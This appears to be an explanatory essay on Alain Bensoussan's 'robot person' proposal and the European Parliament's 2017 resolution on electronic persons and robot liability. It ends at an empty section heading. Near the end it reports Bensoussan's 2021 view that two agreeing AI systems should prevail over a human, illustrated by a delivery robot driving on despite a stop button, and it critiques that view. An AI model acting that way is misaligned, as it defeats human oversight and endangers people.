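# Alain Bensoussan and the European Parliament's 2017 debate on "electronic persons"

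## What the European Parliament asked for in February 2017

Alain Bensoussan is a French technology lawyer who has argued since 2013 that robots should have their own legal personality. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission, the EU executive body that proposes its laws, to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". The idea was close to Bensoussan's own, and he publicly praised the vote.

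### Legal personality and the power to request a law

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Human beings have it, and the law also gives it to some non-human things, such as companies. A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease, sue a supplier and go bankrupt in its own name. If one of its lorries runs into a shop front, the shopkeeper sues the company, which pays from its own assets. The shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Nobody has to believe that a company is alive for it to have legal personality, which gives outsiders one party to deal with and one pool of money to claim against.

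A robot has no such standing. In law it is property, so it cannot owe or pay money.

Parliament could not have changed this by itself. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation, which Parliament and the member states' ministers then amend and adopt. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament can request a proposal by a majority of all its members (376 out of 751 in 2017), not just of those voting. The Commission may decline if it gives its reasons. Parliament made its formal request in paragraph 65 of its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). It asked for a directive, a type of EU law that each member state writes into its own law, and set out the recommended content in an annex. The resolution therefore did not change anyone's liability when it passed.

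### From the draft to the plenary

The text began as a draft of 31 May 2016 by Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Under the draft, electronic persons would have "specific rights and obligations", including making good any damage they caused. Six other committees gave opinions, and the Legal Affairs Committee approved an amended report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* (2017), a news item on that vote, still quoted the phrase about rights and obligations.

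The phrase is missing from the resolution that Parliament adopted five weeks later. The committee must have removed it, because the minutes of the plenary sitting list only two amendments to the point on electronic persons. Both proposed deleting the whole point, and both failed. Parliament therefore adopted the wording of the committee's final text, which Delvaux (2017) tabled on 27 January as *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*.

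The change removed only a few words, but its legal effect was fairly large. An entity with "rights and obligations" is a legal person in the ordinary sense, which raises the question of which rights it has. After the cut, the text specified only that an electronic person would be responsible for making good the damage it caused. The May draft, and press reports that relied on it, described a more ambitious proposal than the one Parliament voted on.

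### The gap in liability law

Delvaux and her committee started from the question of who pays, rather than what robots are. Recitals AB to AI of the resolution (the lettered reasons that precede its numbered requests) lay out the problem.

Suppose a delivery robot that learns its routes from its own trips takes a corner in a way nobody taught it and breaks a pedestrian's leg. Under the fault rules, as Parliament described them in recital AD, the pedestrian must show that a particular person was at fault and could have foreseen and avoided what the robot did, and here perhaps nobody could. The pedestrian can also claim under product liability, which makes producers liable for damage caused by defective products and which EU countries then applied under a 1985 directive. That requires proof of the damage, the defect and the link between them. Parliament took the view in recital AH that the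 directive covered only manufacturing defects, and a robot that learned its harmful behaviour after leaving the factory may have none. In recital AF Parliament concluded that, where a robot takes autonomous decisions, the traditional rules would not identify who had to pay compensation.

Recital AG raises a similar difficulty about contracts. If a machine chooses its own counterparties, negotiates the terms and decides whether to perform, rules based on human intention are hard to apply.

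The recitals give good grounds for thinking that the law of 2017 left some victims without a clear defendant, but much weaker grounds for concluding that the defendant has to be the robot. In recital AD, Parliament noted that makers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. Strict liability, as Parliament itself defined it in paragraph 54, requires proof of damage and its cause, but not of fault. A legislature that makes the owner of a delivery robot strictly liable has therefore settled who pays, however unpredictable the robot may be. In recital AH, Parliament doubted that strict liability would be enough because of the need to prove a defect, but that requirement comes from the product liability directive and is not part of strict liability in general.

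Parliament did treat the second idea as an open question. In recital AC, it asked whether robots fit the existing legal categories or need a new one "with its own specific features and implications". Members approved those words in a separate vote, by 433 to 170 with 7 abstentions.

### Six options, and the request itself

Paragraph 59 lists six possible solutions. The European Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of all of them when it assessed the impact of a future law.

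The first is compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, modelled on car insurance and bought by the producer or owner. The second is a compensation fund that would do more than cover damage where there is no insurance. The third would limit the liability of any manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributes to the fund or joins in taking out insurance, capping what a victim could claim from them. The fourth is a choice between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a separate fund for each category, and between a single contribution when the robot goes on the market and periodic contributions during its life. The fifth is a public EU register linking each robot's number to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and the limits of the fund's liability for damage to property.

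The sixth, point (f), made the resolution famous. "In the long run" the law might create a specific status for robots, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous ones would be electronic persons, "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament added that electronic personality might apply wherever robots take autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. This second clause is much looser than the first and could cover the contract-making machines described in recital AG.

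Together, the six options come close to describing a company. The first five include a registration number, a pool of money and limited liability for those who contribute to it, and point (f) would add legal personality. Legal personality would be of little use without the other options, since a robot with no assets could not pay the damages it owed. But Parliament did not present the options as a package, and the first five work without an electronic person.

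Parliament did not specify how long the long run is, but in paragraph 51 it had asked for a law on questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, which gives some idea of the scale. In paragraph 56 it noted that responsibility must lie with a human and not with a robot, "at least at the present stage". The liberal group, ALDE, had asked for a separate vote on those last words, and Parliament kept them, so the paragraph did not rule out robot responsibility permanently.

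The annex is a better guide than paragraph 59 to what Parliament wanted, because it contains the recommended content of the directive. In it, Parliament recommends an obligatory insurance scheme, which could require producers to insure the robots they make, and a fund for cases where no insurance cover exists. The choice between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, under which the person best placed to minimise the risk is liable rather than whoever was negligent, would depend on an in-depth evaluation by the Commission. Parliament also asks for a common definition of smart robots, an EU-wide register for traceability, and access to source code when investigators need it after an accident. Except in cases of damage to property, no solution should restrict the damages a victim can recover merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. The rest of the annex is a charter on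 robotics, with a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users.

The resolution's annex does not mention electronic persons. The closest passage is a sentence on research funding in the preamble to the engineers' code, which states that such a code "should consider humans, not robots, as the responsible agents". Parliament requested a law that would include insurance and a fund, and asked the Commission to consider personhood while preparing it.

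### The debate of 15 February

Members debated the report the evening before the vote. The European Parliament's verbatim record, *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki (debata)* (2017), has a Polish title but gives the speeches in the members' own languages. Delvaux opened by assuring members that robots are not human and would not be likened to humans. She named two options for liability, strict liability and risk management, and said the essential thing was that victims be compensated. She wanted rules only where necessary, an ethical charter for programmers, and a debate that extended beyond scientists and engineers, but she did not mention electronic persons.

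Several of Delvaux's opponents thought that electronic personality would free the wrong people from responsibility. Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the far-right ENF group, said that Delvaux should have stopped at compulsory insurance and a guarantee fund, because a personality for robots would free their makers and users of all responsibility and delight powerful lobbies. Marijana Petir, a Croatian member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), made the same point about makers and owners, and added that nobody knew how such a status could work in practice. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who had drafted the industry committee's opinion, argued that consumers cannot be active and empowered if all the responsibility moves onto robots or manufacturers when something goes wrong. She made this objection to strict liability as much as to electronic personality.

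Others objected to the category itself. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, called it "pure science fiction" to think of robots as anything like humans. Petir held that law arises from life, and that robots are objects because they are products of human minds and hands. Lebreton cited the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain for the view that a human person has a spiritual existence to which no artificial intelligence can compare. Jiří Pospíšil, a Czech member of the EPP, argued that European law descends from Roman law and has recognized natural persons and legal persons for two thousand years. Adding a third kind, he said, would be a revolutionary step to take so lightly.

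The sharpest exchange began when Arne Gericke, a German conservative, likened the report to a pulp novel and called legal personality for robots a "bioethical no-go". He challenged Delvaux to explain the passage on electronic persons, which he read out as paragraph 56. It is in paragraph 59, and he left out the part that asks the Commission only to explore the idea. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Socialist, replied that companies have legal personality too and that the report plainly treats robots as machines, and she asked whether he had read it. Gericke said some passages still needed correcting, so that no car could end up with legal personality while its manufacturer escaped liability.

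Regner's comparison is a good answer to Charanzová, since the law has long given personality to things that nobody mistakes for people, but it is no answer to Lebreton, Petir or Gericke. Limited liability is a major reason people set up companies, and a manufacturer that could place each robot behind a separate legal person might well get the same protection. How much protection it got would depend on how much money the law required behind the robot, which point (f) does not specify. José Bové, a French Green, gave another reason to resist the analogy. The law of persons, he said, had so far covered only human beings and groups of human beings, which would include a company but not a robot.

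In her closing speech, Delvaux returned to legal personality for robots, which she called the question that makes people angry. She told members that the report asked the Commission to examine the solutions under discussion and did not say that robots must have legal personality. She was astonished that a parliament should refuse to debate ideas that were already in books and had schools of thought behind them. She asked members to look at the question calmly, argue, listen and then decide.

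### The votes

Parliament voted the next day on the amendments that Petir and Gericke had urged their colleagues to support. Amendment 8, from a cross-party group of more than 38 members, and the identical amendment 13, from the Eurosceptic EFDD group, would have deleted point (f) and so removed electronic persons from the resolution. *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the Polish edition of the European Parliament's official minutes, records that Parliament rejected them by 313 votes to 285, with 20 abstentions. They would have passed if 15 of the members who voted against them had voted in favour.

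The vote followed left-right lines only loosely. Most liberals, nearly all the Greens and most members of the conservative and far-right groups voted to delete the option. Most Socialists and most of the radical left voted to keep it, although the Italian Socialists voted 17 to 4 for deletion. The EPP was split. Its German members favoured deletion by 16 to 12 and its Polish members opposed it by 20 to 1, according to the count by country on Parltrack, a website that compiles Parliament's procedure files. The EFDD's thirteen Italian members voted against their own group's amendment. Gericke himself was recorded as voting against deletion and had his vote corrected afterwards. Eleven others also filed corrections, but together these would have changed the totals by only a vote or two.

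Parliament adopted the whole resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*, and the minutes confirm this count. The online summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017) instead gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, which Parltrack repeats. That was the result of a roll call taken shortly before, on whether recital AD should describe makers and owners as "strictly" liable or merely as liable. Gènéthique's *Delvaux report adopted* gives 313 to 285 with 20 abstentions, which was the vote on deleting point (f). With 396 votes, the resolution cleared the Article 225 threshold by 20, a much smaller margin than Parliament's summary suggests.

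After the vote, Delvaux complained on Twitter that a "coalition of the right" had refused an open debate. Members had struck out her call for a discussion of a basic income, by 328 votes to 286, and a recital on examining a tax on robots, by 302 to 288. The proposal on electronic persons stayed in, with 285 members opposed.

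## Bensoussan's proposal for a robot person

Bensoussan proposed the "robot person" (*personne-robot*) as a new legal category alongside human beings and companies. Each robot person would have its own name, some money and a representative.

### From a magazine column to two books

In *Réflexions sur la personne robot* (2018), published in the French robotics magazine Planète Robots, Bensoussan traced the idea of a robot person to the magazine's January–February 2013 issue. He was the magazine's publication director by 2020. At first he was cautious. In 2013 he found it hard to conceive of a robot answering for damage except through its master, much as a child answers through its parents, and he suggested exploring a status comparable to a company's. In December 2012 euRobotics, an EU-funded research programme, had already suggested an "electronic personality" with a public register and a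 minimum of assets.

His law firm founded the Association du droit des robots (ADDR) in January 2014 to call for a legal framework specific to robotics. Courleux (2015), in *Maître Alain Bensoussan Code informatique, fichiers et libertés*, described the association as a forum for academics, judges and company lawyers. Bensoussan then set out his theory in the 149-page *Droit des robots* (Bensoussan and Bensoussan, 2015), written with Jérémy Bensoussan, also a lawyer. The founder and the legal director of Aldebaran Robotics, the company behind the humanoid robot Pepper, wrote the prefaces. The Bensoussans' *IA, robots et droit* (2019) extended the work to contracts, consumer law, criminal law and other fields.

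According to *Intelligence artificielle : un avocat milite pour la notion de "personnalité robot"* (Jost, 2016), the 2015 book also presents Bensoussan's charter for robots. The charter's ten short articles are the most precise statement of what he wanted.

### The argument

Bensoussan starts from the difference between a robot and an automaton. He told Rozenfeld (2021), in *IA : pour un droit de rupture*, that an automaton always does the same thing under the same conditions, whereas a robot is autonomous in both its decisions and its movements. People teach it the rules, but nobody can know how it will apply them. Two self-driving cars from the same manufacturer will behave differently if one learned to drive in London and the other in Mexico City.

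Bensoussan infers from this that robots have a kind of freedom. Corval (2023), in *Les revendications de droits pour les robots*, reconstructs his argument as being that if the producer, operator and owner cannot fully predict what a robot will do, it has a margin of indeterminacy analogous to the freedom of legal subjects. Bensoussan made the point more strongly in *Droit des robots* (2015), an interview with the law journal Recueil Dalloz that shares its title with the book. He argued that a robot that can be its own legislator, even within limits humans have set, has some freedom, however residual, and that this is enough to justify a new status.

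Bensoussan argues that robots do not fit the old categories. In *Le droit des robots de l'I.A. et la robohumanité* (Bensoussan, 2017), he wrote that they are not "objects plus", because they take decisions, and not "humans minus", because they have neither consciousness nor feeling. In *Interview d'Alain Bensoussan, Avocat spécialiste du droit numérique* (Auvray, 2017), he said that they are not pets, tools or toasters either. His case for legal personality therefore does not depend on robots having an inner life, so pointing out that they lack one does not refute it.

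Bensoussan cites company law as a precedent. In the nineteenth century, legislators wanted investors to be able to pool their money, so they gave companies a legal personality separate from their shareholders'. Bensoussan describes human beings as having a "general" legal personality and companies a "particular" one. Robots would get a third, which he called "singular" when he spoke to Piveteau (2020), in *Relation Homme-Robot*. If the law could grant personality to a trading company, which has no physical form, he sees no obstacle in principle to granting it to a robot.

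The weakest step in Bensoussan's argument is inferring freedom from unpredictability. A horse also learns from experience and surprises its rider, yet the law usually makes its keeper liable. Bensoussan openly based much of his case on future robots. He told Recueil Dalloz in 2015 that existing rules could probably handle most of the robots then in use, and that the new status would become usable as the technology advanced.

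Some would simply make the manufacturer strictly liable. Bensoussan told Rozenfeld that such a rule resembles parents' liability for their children and makes sense for a transitional period. He argues that once each car has learned its own habits, the rule assigns responsibility arbitrarily, and he does not expect arbitrary law to last. But strict liability has never depended on who shaped the behaviour. Bensoussan himself recounted in a March 2013 column for Planète Robots, *Les robots sont-ils responsables de leurs actes?*, that accidents with machines had already pushed the law from liability for fault towards no-fault liability for "things", a word that courts read more and more widely.

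### What a robot person would consist of

The final version of the charter, *Charte des droits des robots* (Bensoussan, 2015), defines a robot as a machine with artificial intelligence that makes autonomous decisions, can move by itself in public or private places, and acts in concert with people. Each robot has a name, an identification number, capital and a legal representative, who may be a human being or a company. This definition is so broad that even a vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a flat might need a legal representative.

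Each robot's identification number would refer to an entry in a civil register. French social security numbers begin with 1 for men and 2 for women, and in 2013 Bensoussan suggested 3 for robots. He intended the numbers for robots that work among the public, so that a victim could trace whoever was responsible for the robot. Each robot would also have capital, similar to a company's share capital, and the amount would depend on the harm the robot could do. A guarantee fund might supplement this capital.

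Bensoussan set out the liability rule in early 2017, calling it "asymmetric two-phase" liability. In principle, the robot is liable to the victim. If it has passed a certification, the law only presumes it liable, which normally means the defence can try to prove otherwise. The exception is fraud. Insurance is compulsory, and the charter requires an insurer known to be solvent.

Liability also depends on evidence, so the charter requires records of every operation to be kept for one month, and manufacturing documents for the robot's working life plus five years. Bensoussan compared the operation records to an aircraft's black box. He acknowledged that they also show what the user does, and wanted a balance between safety and privacy. Every robot must have an emergency stop, which could be a physical button, a phone or a voice command.

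"Digital dignity" is the least settled component. In early 2017 Bensoussan defined it as a ban on using artificial intelligence to violate human dignity. The charter gives the robot itself a right to dignity, but limits that right to the personal data the robot stores, so in practice it mostly protects the people whose data is held. Corval calls the charter's protection of the machine rather vague and symbolic.

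Bensoussan later went further in *Le droit naturel base de la personne robot ?* (Planète Robots, 2018), where he turned to natural law, the idea that some rights follow from a being's nature whatever legislators decide, and wrote of a robot's right to "sovereignty". In *Il est temps de doter les robots d'une raison d'être* (Planète Robots, 2020), he wanted to protect robots from mistreatment as their intelligence came closer to ours. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that robots have neither consciousness nor feeling. If robots cannot be hurt, it is unclear what in their nature would give them a right not to be mistreated.

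### A delivery robot and 40,000 euros

The example of the delivery robot that broke a pedestrian's leg, with a few more invented details, can show how the parts of the proposal fit together. A grocer rents the robot from a leasing company. The robot has a registered number, 10,000 euros of capital and an insurance policy, and the damage comes to 40,000 euros.

Suppose first that the robot has no certificate. The pedestrian finds its representative through the register and claims against the robot, which is liable in principle. The insurer pays her 40,000 euros. Bensoussan confirmed to Rozenfeld that this would be liability without fault, and agreed that car accidents were a very good comparison, especially for pedestrians. The comparison fits the victim's situation but gives less support to the idea of a robot person, since motor insurers pay injured pedestrians although no car has legal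 personality.

If the policy stops at 25,000 euros, the capital supplies another 10,000 and 5,000 is missing. Bensoussan's answer is a "cascade" of liable people, but he kept changing the order:

- In the draft charter, Bensoussan (2014), *Charte des droits des robots*, the user comes first, then those who financed the robot's capital, then the owner, and last the designer of its intelligence.
- In a column of early 2015, Planète Robots (2015), the designer of the artificial intelligence is the main person liable.
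- In the Recueil Dalloz interview that July, the supplier of the intelligence comes first, then the user, then the owner.
- In the charter of September 2015, the user is first again, followed by the maker of the AI platform, the makers of the components and the owner.

The grocer would therefore have been first in line for liability in 2014, second in July 2015 and first again in September. The charter also leaves open whether these people pay only when the robot's money runs out, or whether the victim can claim from them directly. Under the charter alone, the user is presumed liable from the start, so the grocer could owe the full 40,000 euros and the robot nothing. That conflicts with the 2017 rule, which makes the robot liable.

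If the robot has a certificate, its representative can try to rebut the presumption, but Bensoussan's statement of the rule does not specify what would rebut it. An example he gave Piveteau suggests an answer. If a cyclist crosses when the highway code forbids it and a robot fails to anticipate this, he said, the robot has made a wrong prediction but has not malfunctioned. On that reasoning, a pedestrian who stepped out against a red light might get no compensation from a certified robot. Certification would give manufacturers a reason to submit to testing, but the loss would fall on someone who never chose to deal with the robot. It is also hard to reconcile with Bensoussan's view, in the same 2017 text, that leaving a robot's victims without compensation is unthinkable.

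If someone obtained the certificate by fraud, the robot would presumably be fully liable again and the pedestrian would recover her 40,000 euros. It is also unclear whether the insurer could then recover the money from the fraudster. If the pedestrian first sees a lawyer after six weeks, the log of the accident might be gone, because it has a one-month limit and the charter does not require anyone to keep it longer after an accident.

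The best case for the robot person comes from how Bensoussan divided responsibility when he spoke to Piveteau. Manufacturers are responsible for the code, and users for the training they are told to carry out, such as driving a car over the same route fifty times so that it learns to park. If the log proves that the grocer skipped the prescribed training, the grocer is liable. But if the code was sound and the grocer did the training properly, neither the manufacturer nor the grocer is at fault for the pedestrian's broken leg. The robot's insurance and capital would then cover the injury.

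### How far a robot resembles a company

Someone would still have to supply the robot's capital. Shareholders put capital into a company because they hope for a profit. Only the 2014 draft of the charter mentions people who financed the robot's capital, and it made them liable after the user, which is close to the opposite of limited liability. Bensoussan dropped them in 2015 without naming another source of funds. The charter also doesn't provide for the robot to keep its delivery fees, so its capital would shrink with each claim unless someone topped it up.

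It is also unclear what the robot's assets would be. Corval describes the capital in the 2015 book as a compensation fund, but in his 2018 column on natural law Bensoussan described the robot's estate as the goods inherent in its operation. If that means its battery, body and software, the pedestrian with a claim for 40,000 euros might recover only the value of a used delivery robot.

The other difference is that a company acts through human beings. Its directors make the decisions, and a court can punish them or shareholders can replace them. A robot's legal representative could receive the pedestrian's claim and sign the settlement, but would not have chosen to cut the corner. Bensoussan thought this difference helped his case, because a robot really does act by itself, whereas a company cannot act without people and so its personality is a fiction. But legislators could safely give companies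 personality partly because there were people inside them to hold to account, so the precedent of companies supports his proposal less as robots become more independent.

In 2020 he tried to extend the analogy with companies. A French law of 2019 allows companies to write a *raison d'être*, a purpose beyond profit, into their articles. Bensoussan told Planète Robots that designers or users should likewise define a purpose for robots, publish it and build it into the source code. Directors can argue over what a sentence about the good of humanity requires, but turning it into instructions for a delivery robot is much harder.

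He also pointed out that New Zealand and India had given rivers legal personality, and found it hard to imagine robots having fewer rights than certain rivers. But those measures protect the rivers from human harm, whereas most of the charter protects people from robots. The comparison therefore supports his later argument about mistreatment better than his argument about compensation.

*Should android (robots) be given legal personality?*, a French legal study, separates two justifications that Bensoussan tends to conflate: that personality is a useful legal technique, and that robots are acquiring a freedom to decide. Bensoussan gave the second justification to Huet (2017) in *Me Alain Bensoussan*, a month after the vote, saying that robots need a personality of their own because they can learn without limit and take decisions autonomously. The company precedent supports only the first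 justification, since companies were given personality for reasons other than freedom to decide. The usefulness of robot personality also has to be judged against Parliament's other options, which would compensate the pedestrian too. Bensoussan insists that his status would not clear manufacturers of responsibility, and they can indeed still be held liable under the cascade. This partly answers the fear Gericke and Lebreton expressed in Parliament, but it also gives the robot person a smaller role.

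## How Bensoussan received the resolution and how far it matched his proposal

Bensoussan welcomed electronic personality well before Parliament voted on it. In October 2016, in Planète Robots' *La robotique et l'intelligence artificielle à usage civil*, he described Delvaux's draft as the first concrete work on fitting robots into European law, and electronic personality as its most innovative contribution. He added that the status was central to the thinking of his association, ADDR. He quoted the draft correctly, including the phrase about rights and obligations, but did not mention that Delvaux had only listed the status as one option for the Commission to explore. He also told readers that Parliament wanted to make robots electronic persons, a claim he took from a headline in Le Figaro, although Parliament had not yet voted.

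In March 2017 Bensoussan used Delvaux to support his own proposal. He wrote in Alain Bensoussan Avocats' *Les droits de l'homme de l'intelligence artificielle* that robots needed a "singular" legal personality so that they could count as electronic persons, who according to Delvaux would have "rights and duties". His footnote cites the report that the Legal Affairs Committee adopted on 12 January, but the committee had cut those words. The mistake is understandable, since the press was still quoting the old phrase and he seems to have written the column before the plenary vote.

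His column in the next issue, *Le droit des robots de l'I.A. et la robohumanité*, was more accurate. He dated the resolution to February 2016, a year too early, but correctly wrote that Parliament had requested a directive that took account of its recommendations. He did not claim that the directive would include legal personality for robots. He also wrote that Europe was showing the way.

Bensoussan gave his warmest praise on 2 June 2017, when he told Auvray that Parliament, its Legal Affairs Committee and Delvaux deserved congratulations for drawing up a roadmap towards "what we call the robot person". He said the vote put Parliament ahead of the member states and public demand. He expected European rules to make robots less frightening and so help the public accept them.

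In the same interview he said that Parliament had "expressly" requested a directive that included the eventual creation of a legal personality for robots. This merged two separate requests. Parliament had expressly requested a directive in paragraph 65 and had asked the Commission in paragraph 59 to consider personality among other options. When quoting point (f), Bensoussan kept the words "in the long run" but ended the first quotation at "responsible", omitting "for making good any damage". He also left out the qualifier ("possibly" in the English text) before the clause on robots that make autonomous decisions.

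In July 2018 Bensoussan opened a column in Planète Robots by writing that everything had started with the European Commission's proposal to give robots legal personality, a sentence the magazine repeated in large type. The Commission had made no such proposal. He may have meant Parliament's request to the Commission, since he went on to trace the proposal to Delvaux's report and the resolution. Delvaux had corrected a similar misunderstanding three months earlier, pointing out that Parliament had simply asked the Commission to analyse the consequences, according to Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*.

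These errors were probably careless, because Bensoussan described the request correctly in spring 2017 and quoted point (f) almost in full in 2018. But all of them except the wrong date made official support look firmer than it was. A reader who knew the resolution only through his columns and interviews would have thought that Parliament had endorsed robot personhood and, by 2018, that the Commission had too.

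### The two schemes compared

| | 2017 resolution | Bensoussan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compensation for victims | Compensation for victims, and a status that fits the robot's autonomy |
| Rights of the robot | None specified | Digital dignity; later, protection from mistreatment |
| Who pays | Left open, with electronic persons as a long-term option | The robot, backed by a "cascade" of people |
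| Register | EU-wide, for the categories that need it | A civil register with a name and number for each robot |
| Insurance | Compulsory for some categories; the producer or owner buys it | Compulsory for every robot |
| Recording of actions | A "black box" that also records the logic of decisions; no set period | A "black box", with records kept for one month |
| Software without a body | Outside the definition of a smart robot | Outside the 2015 charter, but included in March 2017 |
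| Timing | "In the long run" | More and more pressing (2017); within ten years (2021) |
| Human control | At all times | At all times (2017); not if two AI systems agree (2021) |

The practical parts of the resolution closely match Bensoussan's proposal, though Parliament wanted more detailed records. Bensoussan wanted a record of the robot's major and minor actions. In paragraph 12, Parliament asked for a black box that records every transaction and the logic that contributed to the machine's decisions. If the grocer's delivery robot cut a corner and broke a pedestrian's leg, Bensoussan's log would show that it cut the corner, while Parliament's should also help explain why. But Parliament did not specify how long anyone had to keep the data.

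Parliament and Bensoussan also agreed that people should answer for what they teach a robot. Under paragraph 56, the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility, and Bensoussan later told Piveteau that users answer for the training they are told to carry out. Both treated what a robot learns by itself differently. Bensoussan would have the robot pay for it, while Parliament wanted a human to be responsible, at least for the time being.

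None of these shared parts requires the robot to be a person, so the overlap is weak evidence that Bensoussan and Parliament agreed on legal personality.

On personality, Bensoussan was considerably closer to the draft of May 2016 than to the final resolution. In that draft, *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, Delvaux (2016) called for rules on how a machine could be held "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts. Under the draft, a fund could have received investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services, which would have given robots something like the income that Bensoussan's charter lacks. The draft also included the principle that the more autonomous a robot is, the less responsibility other parties should bear.

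All three passages are missing from the resolution. In their place, Parliament asked for clarity about the liability of the "various actors" around the robot, said that a trainer's responsibility should increase with the robot's autonomy, and added that for now a human must be responsible. Even the draft did not accept Bensoussan's main philosophical argument. Both versions describe a robot's autonomy as "of a purely technological nature", which does not support his inference from autonomy to freedom.

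Bensoussan at first distinguished electronic personality from his own proposal, but he later dropped the distinction and so could count the resolution as support for his theory. In *EuRobotics* (2015), a column republished by Lexing, the network of law firms he heads, he found euRobotics' company-based model of "electronic personality" unsatisfactory because companies do not decide for themselves. But in June 2017 he used companies as his precedent and presented Parliament's electronic persons as a step towards the robot person. In 2021 he told Rozenfeld that legal personality, electronic personality and a new body of law were all "a bit the same thing".

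The two schemes also cover different machines. Parliament's definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support". A program that negotiates the grocer's supply contracts from a remote server would probably fall outside it, although Parliament worried about contract-making machines in recital AG. In March 2017 Bensoussan wanted a civil status for software robots as well as physical ones. This went beyond his own charter, which applies only to machines that can move. He told Rozenfeld in 2021 that he saw robots and AI as the same thing, then added that robots also move and sense their surroundings. If he meant that programs should be persons too, his proposal would have covered far more systems than Parliament's.

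Bensoussan's timetable was fairly close to Parliament's. In his March 2017 column, he wrote that the need for a new status was becoming more pressing, but accepted that ordinary law still worked for smart prostheses and surgical robots because they only assist people. In 2021 he predicted that robots would have the equivalent of a legal personality within ten years, so by about 2031. Parliament had asked for a law on questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, which means up to 2032. But it had only asked the Commission to examine personhood, whereas Bensoussan predicted that it would come.

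### Who has the last word

In paragraph 3, Parliament considered it essential to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". Bensoussan agreed in his March 2017 column, where he called for a compulsory emergency stop so that a human could take control of the robot at any moment. Under the model licence in Parliament's annex, designers should likewise include "kill switches".

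Four years later he took a different view. When Rozenfeld asked him whether the human's decision or the machine's should prevail, he replied that if two artificial intelligences agree, they should prevail over the human. He said the human should decide only when the two cannot agree on a solution, which he expected to be extremely rare.

Suppose the delivery robot has two such systems and both judge the pavement to be clear, but the grocer sees through the robot's camera that a child is stepping out from behind a van, and presses the stop button. The robot would stop under the 2017 rule but drive on under the 2021 rule, taken literally. Bensoussan may have been thinking of decisions too fast for any human to make, since he said that self-driving cars already applied early versions of the 2021 rule. But he did not limit it to those cases or explain how it fits with a stop button. The 2021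 rule is also risky because two systems that learned from similar data can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

In paragraph 33 of the resolution, Parliament wanted a human surgeon always to do the initial planning of a treatment and make the final decision to carry it out. Under Bensoussan's 2021 rule, two systems that agreed could overrule the surgeon. He gave the 2021 interview long after he praised the resolution, so his praise was not inconsistent at the time, but his changed position directly conflicts with paragraph 3.

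### Whether he influenced the report

There is no known evidence that Bensoussan or his association influenced the Delvaux report. He had argued for robot personality for three years before the draft appeared, and he liked the result, but in the columns and interviews discussed here he did not claim to have advised Delvaux or her colleagues.

The committee's working group on robotics, set up in January 2015, consulted experts, and Bensoussan could have been one of them. The explanatory statement that Delvaux attached to the final report describes the experts as "from very diverse backgrounds" but does not name them. The European Parliament's web page about the group, *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three meeting dates in 2016 but no list of experts.

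The European Parliament's draft programme for a workshop on 17 October 2016, *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists as speakers the computer scientists Francesca Rossi and Murray Shanahan, the French parliamentarian Jean-Yves Le Déaut, and Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer who was to comment on Delvaux's draft. It does not list Bensoussan, but the organisers had not yet filled the keynote slot.

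The committee had also commissioned a study from Nevejans, whose list of references contains nothing by Bensoussan. *Règles européennes de droit civil en robotique* (Nevejans, 2016) rejected the whole idea of robot personality as both useless and incongruous. She argued that if a human acts for the electronic person, the complicated legal mechanism serves no purpose. If no human does, a machine without will or consciousness would have to act for itself in law, which she considered impossible. Bensoussan's robot person has a legal representative, so the first half of her argument applies to it. That half is not conclusive, since it would apply to companies too. But she added that insurance, perhaps combined with a fund, would compensate victims much better, and his proposal does not really overcome that objection.

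Nevejans also asked what rights a robot could possibly have, and imagined a farm robot demanding holidays and a care robot asking for wages before it looked after an elderly person. The committee later removed the "rights" and the payments to robots from the text but kept electronic persons as an option. Her criticism may have contributed to these changes, although the sequence of events does not prove it.

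Others had raised similar ideas before the draft, some of them directly with the committee. *Issues of privacy and electronic personhood in robotics* (Gunther, Loffler and colleagues, 2012) used the term "electronic personhood" before Bensoussan's first column on the subject in January 2013. In September 2014 Andrea Bertolini and Erica Palmerini, lawyers at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, wrote a paper at the committee's request for the collection *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2014). They suggested that the law might even recognise personal robots as legal persons, as it does corporations.

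Delvaux's draft is closest in wording to the euRobotics green paper of December 2012. The AI and Robot Law Research Centre's *Suggestion for a green paper on the legal framework for robotics* (2013) records that a research centre at the University of Würzburg helped develop the green paper's proposals. According to Bensoussan's summary in the 2015 column, the green paper proposed the status of "electronic persons", with specific rights and obligations, for robots that take decisions or interact with people. Delvaux's draft uses the same name, the same phrase about rights and obligations, and nearly the same two conditions. It does not use Bensoussan's term, "robot person".

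Lexing also shows that Bensoussan knew the green paper well, including its register and its minimum assets requirement, which would depend on the robot's field of action, risks and autonomy. His charter has close counterparts to both. The resemblance between his proposal and Delvaux's could therefore come from a shared source.

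## Why the Commission did not pursue personhood, and how Bensoussan answered

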